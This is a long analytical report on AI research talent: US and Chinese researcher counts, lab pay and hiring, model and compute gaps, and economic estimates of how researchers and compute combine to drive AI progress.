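Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026) reports that only about 70 employers have paid the fee, for a total of 85 applications. The proposed rule would cover every petition under the annual cap, including those for people with advanced degrees. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, so companies would bear most of the cost. A frontier lab can afford the proposed $103,265 for someone it badly wants, but a start-up may not be able to pay that for a new graduate. The fee would therefore reduce the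 future supply of researchers more than it would stop the best-known ones from moving. The existing fee came too late to explain much of the change between 2022 and 2025.

China has had little success recruiting foreigners with special visas, research grants and other incentives, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). Carnegie's figures are consistent with this, since few authors working in China took their first degree outside the country. China has become the largest employer in the sample almost entirely by training and keeping its own researchers.

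### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), published by the Hoover Institution, traces the careers of 356 researchers who co-wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could find, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

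The figure is uncertain because 85 authors have no known affiliation. It would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. Either way, a large part of the team behind a leading Chinese model had no recorded career outside the country.

Experience abroad still seems to matter within the company. Eighty of the authors had been affiliated with an American institution, and Johnston and Zegart call them the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. The median for all authors was 681, although a few heavily cited papers can raise an average far above the median. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, ten had spent their whole careers in China.

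Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. DeepSeek papers are a poor sample for measuring this, because Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States would rarely appear on them. Carnegie's finding that 87 of 100 researchers remained in the United States is better evidence, because Carnegie chose the 100 before knowing where they would go.

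### Who is missing from a conference count

Frontier labs employ many people who never publish at NeurIPS, and much of the conference has little to do with training the largest models. University researchers and students write many of the papers. The count is therefore a better measure of the wider research community than of the few thousand people who set the direction of frontier models.

No single figure describes what share of researchers at American labs come from China or studied there. The Economist found that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. Among US-based NeurIPS authors, about 42% had a Chinese first degree. A leaked list of the original staff at Meta's superintelligence lab showed that half came from China.

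Labs also publish less of their work than they used to, which could distort the comparison between countries. China's lead of 6.4 points is equivalent to about 1,600 authors across the whole conference. If a few large American companies had told their researchers not to publish their results, that could account for much of the gap even if no one had changed jobs. Google's fall from first place might reflect such a restriction, or faster growth at Chinese universities.

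China's lead over the United States seems to grow as the definition of an AI researcher broadens. The research-data company Digital Science puts the number of active AI researchers at 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is a ratio of more than three to one, compared with about 1.2 to one in the more selective NeurIPS count.

### Do more researchers bring better models?

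China's best models are a few months behind those of the United States, though China should be level or slightly ahead if the number of researchers determined progress. Raschka (2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each one, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on a common index and counted the days between the two releases.

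On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and by this measure it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

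Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for new problems.

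China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the Inner Mongolia site's cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity its buildings could use, then sales figures to work out which Huawei chips probably filled them.

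Comparing one site in each country doesn't measure the national gap, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But China's shortage of computing power extends to chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The national gap is probably smaller, because Nvidia sells to customers worldwide and some of its chips end up with Chinese users.

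China has slightly more researchers and far less computing power, yet lags by only three months, so its researchers may be partly making up for its lack of chips. But Chinese labs have also had help that the counts of researchers and computing power don't include.

Part of that help comes from distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without the developer repeating the research behind them. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists distillation as one of three American sources that Chinese companies have relied on, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China. A lab that distils a leading model is partly using the work of the researchers who developed it. Renting chips abroad also gives a lab more computing power than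 a survey of sites in China would show.

Even without distillation, following the leading developers costs less than leading. Once a competitor has shown that a method works, others don't need to repeat all the failed attempts, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A country with few chips could therefore stay three months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

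National totals also don't show differences between companies. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon has access to American researchers and chips. The labs with the strongest American models keep them closed, so comparisons of open models partly reflect business strategy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap depends more on economics than ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

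Moonshot and DeepSeek may be strong because China has so many researchers, but their success may also help China keep more of those researchers. Successful models bring in money, which creates jobs that keep graduates at home.

In November 2026, the US government and American labs moved to cut off all three sources on Parekh's list. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does while China keeps its researchers, then having many researchers was not enough to keep its models close to the frontier. But the restrictions on chips and on copying began together, so even a sharp slowdown would not show which mattered more.

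## How scarce are leading researchers, and what do labs gain by hiring them?

Frontier labs pay a few researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, though many others may be nearly as good. A small advantage in judgement is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on computing. Employers have cut back on young software developers, while some organisations that test AI systems for dangers struggle to find staff.

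### Staff and pay

The most reliable recent headcount figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a factor of about 2.7 a year.

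The total covers all staff, so it is only an upper limit on the number of researchers. Job advertisements give a rough idea of the mix of roles. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the jobs that labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research jobs made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

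Their figures imply that OpenAI had around 700 job openings, only about 50 of them in research. But one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. If 12% of Anthropic's existing staff were researchers, it would have about 640 of them. The real number is probably higher, because sales hiring increased sharply only recently.

Comparisons with other labs are even less precise. Epoch AI collects staff counts from company statements and press reports, but these are also totals. A count for Google DeepMind leaves out many support staff because they work elsewhere in Google, while a count for OpenAI includes such staff.

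Anthropic's staff costs came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which is nearly $1.3 million a year. The per-employee figure appears to use the number of staff at the end of the quarter, so the true average was slightly higher if the company was still growing. It also includes shares given to staff, which accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in personnel costs in the first half of the year, compared with $510 million for cash, according to EconoTimes.

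Shares have made many of these people rich. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the price Anthropic set for its public offering in November. That is about $44 million each, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. The seven cofounders have about $19.9 billion each, so if the total includes them, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million.

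Much of this wealth comes from the rise in Anthropic's value after people joined, so it is a poor measure of what the company had to offer to recruit them. It could still affect the supply of researchers. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Hundreds of experienced people will then be able to afford to retire or start their own labs.

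Public figures for individual researchers' pay are mostly estimates. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for many researchers at frontier labs and over $30 million for the most sought-after. The lab figures come from a website where employees report their pay and, for the top group, from news stories.

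Top pay has risen very quickly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts it at $500,000 in 2017 and at more than $700,000 for leading software engineers around 2023. If these figures and the current estimates are both right, the best-paid researchers now earn about sixty times as much as in 2017. The supply of trained people also grew, and the number of authors at the main machine-learning conference roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 alone. Demand must therefore have grown much faster than supply, or labs must have found a reason to value small differences between people far more than before.

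### Why a small advantage can be worth so much

Epoch AI argues for the second explanation, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect". Rosen argued that slightly better people earn far more than their nearest rivals when one person's work can reach a very large market and several lesser people can't replace one better person. A musician can reach any number of listeners with one recording, whereas a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

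Frontier research meets the first condition because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so an improvement to one model reaches all its users at once. The second condition depends on computing power. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful results from two of them, and an exceptional one from three. If the lab hires more very good researchers, they choose much the same experiments and get the same two results.

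The example assumes that those researchers think alike. If they had different ideas, a second one might find a third result, and hiring many of them would work better. Epoch AI also discusses a less extreme model, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which compares research to picking apples. Each researcher searches independently and finds new ideas at a rate proportional to how many remain. If 100 ideas are within reach of researchers of a given quality, and each researcher finds a fifth of what is left, the first finds 20, the second 16, the third about 13 and the tenth fewer than three.

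In this model, a lab with many good researchers gains little by hiring another of the same quality, but may gain a lot by hiring someone who can find ideas the others would miss. The tenth such hire would add less than the first, though researchers could slow this decline by coordinating their searches.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI estimates that about 60% of the company's computing spending in 2025 went to research and the rest to serving customers. If half now goes to research and 1,000 researchers share it, each directs about $20 million of computing a year.

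A researcher who gets 5% more out of that budget than the next-best candidate gives the lab the equivalent of $1 million of extra computing every year, which is close to Anthropic's average staff cost. The same 5% gain is worth much more when the researcher chooses the experiments for a larger group.

| Computing directed in a year | 1% better spent | 5% better spent | 10% better spent |
|---|---|---|---|
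| $20 million (one researcher) | $0.2 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $200 million (a team of ten) | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion (a programme of 100) | $20 million | $100 million | $200 million |

So a lab could rationally pay $100 million a year to someone only 5% better than a candidate who would accept $1 million. It would have to pay that much only if a rival with a similar budget made a similar offer, and several labs now have such budgets. This salary would look like evidence of a severe shortage. But if the person left research, the lab could hire the other candidate and lose about 5% of one programme's output, which would hardly change AI progress as a whole.

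This also helps explain why pay keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, while its staff has grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. If both rates held, compute spending per employee would rise by about half each year, and the same advantage in judgement would be worth more, even if the supply of researchers stayed the same.

Unlike in the example, labs never know the exact size of a researcher's advantage. Experiments are noisy, so a lab can easily mistake luck for a 5% edge. Epoch AI notes that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and that competition could push pay above what the work is worth to society, as when traders spend huge sums to execute an order slightly sooner than everyone else. Some researchers may be many times better than their colleagues, but pay alone isn't enough evidence of that.

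### Meta's recruitment drive

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI labs by offering researchers very large pay packages. According to press reports collected in Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · 2025*, several top researchers received offers of more than $100 million, and one package was worth about $300 million over four years. Another researcher turned down a package worth about $1.5 billion. The value of such a package usually depends on the share price and on how long the researcher stays.

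Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made its founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Neuron Makers treats Scale AI's full implied value of $29 billion as the price of one founder and a team. That overstates the price, since Meta paid about half that amount and also received nearly half of a working business.

OpenAI was the main source of recruits. They included Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. More than a third of the researcher moves between frontier labs identified in Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026) were from OpenAI to Meta. Keenable compiled the list from web searches, so famous people are overrepresented. A companion list, Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), includes only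 27 moves between all the labs it covers from January 2025 to late August 2026. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff grew by more than 4,000.

Meta lost people too. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, left around the end of 2025 to start a company. According to Kabir, a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after one year.

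Meta's newest models are still well behind the best. Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, scored 44 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65. OpenAI, which lost the most well-known researchers to Meta, remained ahead of it, with GPT-6.2 Astra in second place. Artificial Analysis tested the standard version of Muse Wonder and not Meta's most capable model, Muse Wonder Full, which may have narrowed the gap. Meta has also worked on cheap models, and its Muse Ember scored 36 for about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

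Nobody knows how good Meta's models would have been without the new recruits. Meta was already behind when it made its offers, and companies that are behind have the most reason to offer very high pay. The companies that pay the most might therefore have weaker models even if star researchers help every lab that hires them. The recruits also had little more than a year to set up a new organisation, choose methods and train models, and some of their work will appear only in later releases.

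Meta may have been paying partly for knowledge of which expensive experiments had failed at OpenAI. That knowledge would help Meta catch up without adding much to what the whole field knows. Several nine-figure pay packages were not enough for Meta to take the lead within about fifteen months, but we can't tell from this case whether it chose the wrong people, managed the right ones badly or needed something other than people.

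### What happens when researchers leave

Researchers also change jobs for reasons other than pay. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to move to those labs, according to Fortune (2025). Keenable identified three researchers whom Anthropic hired from Google DeepMind in 2026 and two whom it hired from OpenAI. Rivals have responded with higher pay and strict non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time.

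A few departures should matter more to a small lab than to a large one. Keenable found that two researchers left the start-up Thinking Machines for Meta and five left for OpenAI, including some who had worked there before. Seven people might be a small loss to OpenAI, but at a young company they could include most of the people who understand how it trains its models.

Each of these stories is about a single company, where departures and the state of the research affect each other. Economists have better evidence on universities, because many lost staff at different times and others lost none. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and compared the AI start-ups that students from different universities later founded.

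Students from universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the departing professors had tenure, taught at leading universities or specialised in deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Gofman and Jin think the best explanation is that the students learned less about AI. They also tested for local shocks, such as a university's decline driving away both its professors and its most ambitious students, and judged them unlikely to explain the results.

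Start-ups are only an indirect measure of research, and the study does not count what the professors achieved at their new employers. A professor who helped invent a better training method at Google may have done more for AI progress than they would have by teaching. But the companies that hire professors benefit at once, while other employers find fewer well-taught graduates years later.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) examines researchers who moved from universities to companies. Researchers were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning or had more citations. After the move, their influence, measured by citations, rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed in industry. Companies keep some of their best work secret, so the decline may reflect fewer publications rather than worse research. If so, the hiring company still benefits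 from their work, but people outside it learn less from them.

Both studies rely on data from before ChatGPT, when the pay gap between universities and companies was smaller. More recent evidence is thinner. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) describe friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas leaving for the labs. Both writers worry mainly that society will lose independent experts who can help govern AI. There is no such rush among new PhDs, as the number of AI graduates taking university posts rose between 2022 and 2024. Losing an established professor is different from losing a new graduate, because one professor may train dozens of future researchers over a career.

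### Fewer posts for beginners

While labs bid for experienced researchers, employers have cut back on young programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They found that by July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment among older developers continued to grow.

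Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so some cuts would have happened without AI. But young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI still did worse after the researchers allowed for changes affecting each company as a whole. A company that was only short of money would also have less reason to keep its older, more expensive developers. The pattern fits the idea that AI can more easily replace the routine coding beginners used to do than the judgement of experienced staff.

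Most of these developers would never have become AI researchers, and frontier labs pay a lot for the few beginners they want. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

The cuts could still create a shortage later. Researchers acquire much of their judgement by writing code for small experiments and working out why runs fail, and AI systems now do a growing share of these tasks. Companies also have a weak incentive to train beginners, because a rival can hire them once they are useful. If training someone costs a company $500,000 and half the trainees leave before repaying it, the company spends $1 million for each one who stays. Every company might prefer to leave training to the others, and in five or ten years all of them would have fewer experienced people to hire.

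The usual reply is that AI tools help newcomers learn faster, so they need fewer years of apprenticeship. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found some support for this in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers. Workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Workers who had used the assistant also kept some of their improvement when it stopped working, which suggests that they had learned from it.

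Programming may be different. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete tasks with unfamiliar programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Some participants did well with the assistant, especially those who asked it to explain things instead of letting it write everything. The test took place soon after a short task, so it doesn't measure what happens over years of work.

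Neither study measured research taste. Beginners can try many more ideas in a month when an AI agent handles the coding, and each result is a chance to learn which ideas work. But beginners who never have to debug a failed run may become worse at noticing faulty results. Which effect is larger will depend on the work labs give beginners and how much computing power they let beginners use on mistakes.

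### Evaluation and safety work

Some of the clearest complaints of a shortage come from organisations that check AI systems. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do and whether they might be dangerous, told Business Insider in August 2026 that a lack of people, not money, limits its evaluations. It offers salaries of up to about $503,000. 0dev's summary, *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*, suggests that labs may have to delay releases or take more risks if there are too few evaluators, though this is only a prediction so far.

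METR's top salary is high for a non-profit but less than half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee, including shares. Evaluators need many of the same skills as researchers at frontier labs, and the labs can offer shares that may multiply in value. So METR's trouble hiring may be due more to competition for a limited group of people than to a lack of people able to do the work. Enough money to match the labs' pay would help METR fill its posts, but some of the people it hired would be leaving similar work elsewhere.

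Labs also need specialists from outside computing. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting experts in catastrophic harms to test its models before release, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A weapons expert can spot dangerous information that a machine-learning researcher would miss. Training more computing students does little to increase the supply of such experts, but labs can recruit people who already have long careers in other fields.

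Beginners find few openings in AI safety. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small survey of job posts taken directly from organisations' hiring systems, found that only 11 of 69 named a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four years. Anthropic's job listings, most of them outside safety, had nearly the same share of early-career posts as the survey. Small organisations may have no one free to supervise a beginner, so a shortage of experienced staff can also keep them from training more.

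## Does AI progress depend more on researchers or on compute?

AI research needs both researchers and compute, and nobody yet knows how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The one estimate based on frontier labs gives opposite results depending on whether researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Lab researchers have mostly expected compute to be the tighter limit once labour becomes abundant, though they also thought enough extra labour would at least double the pace of progress.

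### How output depends on both inputs

Economists often describe two inputs that work together with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [aL^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

R is research output, L is research labour and E is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The number r sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). "Constant" means the elasticity stays the same however much of each input a lab has.

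Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and a lab starts with 1 unit of each, so its output is also 1. The lab then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 900 times the labour | Most that extra labour can achieve |
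|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

When the elasticity is 1, the function is called Cobb-Douglas. The formula above is undefined there because r is 0, but it approaches a simpler one, R = L^a × E^(1−a). With equal weights and E fixed, every tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 3.2, so each added researcher contributes less than the one before, but output has no ceiling. Output always has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1. Economists call the inputs complements in that case, and substitutes when the elasticity is above 1.

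R measures combined research effort. Doubling that effort may speed up progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers duplicate each other's work and good ideas get harder to find.

Some people have used an estimate from manufacturing because they lack one for AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI, which cites a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that even this value is low enough for a burst of progress driven by software alone to fizzle out. If labour and capital have equal weights, it would cap output at about five times its present level, however much labour is added. That cap is low for a theory of runaway progress, but a fivefold increase in research would still be enormous by ordinary standards. Epoch AI also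 said that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and there is no particular reason to expect chips and researchers to combine in the same way as machine tools and factory workers.

### How labs divide their spending

Labs spend much more on computing than on people. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. Of that, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and $2.7 billion to computing for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs, so staff made up at most 30% of the total.

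Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, its computing costs were far higher, and the $1.7 billion it spent on staff that quarter was about 15% of its combined staff and computing costs. If half the computing went to research, staff would make up about 25% of the combined cost of staff and research computing. The share for researchers alone would be lower, because the staff figure includes salespeople and lawyers. At MiniMax, staff also made up about a quarter of the combined cost of staff and research computing in 2025.

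These shares may be lower than they used to be. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, although that estimate covers different companies and defines costs differently.

Final training runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released, so experiments alone took somewhat less than nine tenths. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, the final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

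A company that follows the leaders should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this, with about 23% of its compute going to final runs. But a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of that figure. Without MiniMax's video models, the share would be around 12%, close to OpenAI's and Z.ai's.

Labour can be essential even when wages are a small share of spending. A bakery spends little on yeast but can't make bread without it. The wage share instead measures the value of a little more labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending, expressed as a fraction, equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. With a wage share of 10%, 1% more labour would raise output by about 0.1%.

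Large changes in the number of researchers can have very different effects. In a lab with a 10% wage share and an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as many researchers would raise output by only 10%, but losing nine in ten of them would cut it by almost half. In a second lab with the same wage share but an elasticity of 2, the same loss would cut output by only 13%. Because the wage shares are the same today, an outsider couldn't tell from the labs' accounts which one depended heavily on its staff.

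The link between spending shares and value also assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price. If a lab can't find enough good researchers, or buys chips now for use in two years, its wage share will understate what another researcher would be worth to it. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the lab's spending still partly reflects what its managers believe, but managers can be wrong.

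Accounts also record the research work of AI agents as computing, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on this work. If that spending is growing quickly, the wage share could fall while the total amount of research done by humans and AI agents together rises.

### An estimate from four labs

It might be possible to estimate the elasticity from how spending changes as prices change, but not from a single year's spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one lab in one year. DeepMind has the longest record, and DeepSeek has only two years.

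The method relies on how labs respond when chips get cheaper relative to researchers. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and wages stay the same. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, each researcher keeps using the same amount of compute. At an elasticity of 1, each uses ten times as much, so the lab still divides its money in the same way. At an elasticity of 2, each uses a hundred times as much, and the lab's spending shifts heavily towards compute. In symbols,

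ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu plotted one side against the other, comparing each lab mainly with itself in other years, and the slope of the line is their estimate.

The slope was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. At that slope, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labour would go with about 380 times as much compute per researcher.

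This baseline treats a calculation as equally useful to a researcher in 2014 and in 2024. But the largest models grew so much over those years that an experiment close to full size in 2014 would be tiny by comparison in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by how many experiments near the size of its largest models a lab could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

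The same records can support both results. Suppose a lab spends $1 million on wages and $1 million on compute for each researcher. A few years later, wages haven't changed, the price of a calculation has halved, the largest training runs have grown fourfold, and the lab spends $2 million on compute per researcher. Each researcher now has four times as many calculations at half the price per calculation, which implies an elasticity of 2.

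A full-size experiment now needs four times as many calculations, each at half the price, so it costs twice as much as it used to. Each researcher can still run exactly as many experiments as before. The lab therefore didn't replace any experiments with researchers when the price doubled, which implies that the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero.

So the disagreement is about what researchers need from compute. If they need calculations, compute has become cheap and labs have substituted it for labour. If they need experiments at nearly full scale, those have become more expensive, and labs have kept paying for them because hiring more people is no substitute.

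Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The baseline rests on better data. However, if the raw amount of compute were what mattered, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed the result much, but it fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. This counts against the baseline, though it doesn't prove the second version right, since both could be wrong.

They also repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions.

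| Data used | Elasticity, counting calculations | Elasticity, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All labs and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case. That is fair for the second version, where all six estimates are close to zero or negative. The baseline result is less robust. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes, though it is too close to 1 to distinguish from it. The estimate for 2020 onwards rests on 16 observations, and its margin of error also includes values well below 1.

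The last row is a check for a different problem. If researchers became better at using chips, labs might both raise their pay and give them more compute, which would look like a response to prices even though it wasn't. To avoid this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of wages that tracks what skilled workers earn locally, and the estimates hardly changed.

The numbers are rough. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or office staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, pay websites, visa records and news reports. For compute prices, they used chip rental prices and guessed which chips each lab had each year.

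The least reliable number is the amount of research compute, which no lab publishes year by year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs. The gap may come partly from different definitions of training.

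An error in the assumed ratio would change the two estimates only if the size of the error varied over the decade. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this, because assuming a fixed ratio means that one of its two inputs, the number of full-size experiments a lab can run, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

### What a better test would need

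There seems to have been no new estimate since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive and lists nothing more recent on the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model, which covers only how AI labour replaces human labour.

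The best evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI lab. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and seeing which teams make the most progress. They admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

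Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change to tell us much about the elasticity, though. With equal weights, it would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2. No manager can guess that precisely, and research results are noisy enough to hide such a difference even in a real trial. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish these cases better, but few managers have ever seen a team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same. AI agents could make a trial of that size practical, since a lab can add or remove them in an afternoon.

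### What researchers have said

In 2023 CSET published *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents named talent more often than compute as a limit on which projects they took on, and more of them would have spent extra money first on people than on compute. The survey covered AI researchers in general, and few of them were probably training the largest models. It also dates from before AI agents could do much research work, so it is best read as a record of researchers' views at the start of the ChatGPT boom.

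In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five lab researchers and asked them a more extreme question. They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. Each researcher first considered how much sooner the copies would have finished a real project that the researcher had worked on for at least a month. They then estimated how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

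Their guesses for the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how unsure they were. Most said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said this limit already applied. Another listed many things the copies could improve, from the choice of training data to the optimizer, but said that testing each one would still take compute.

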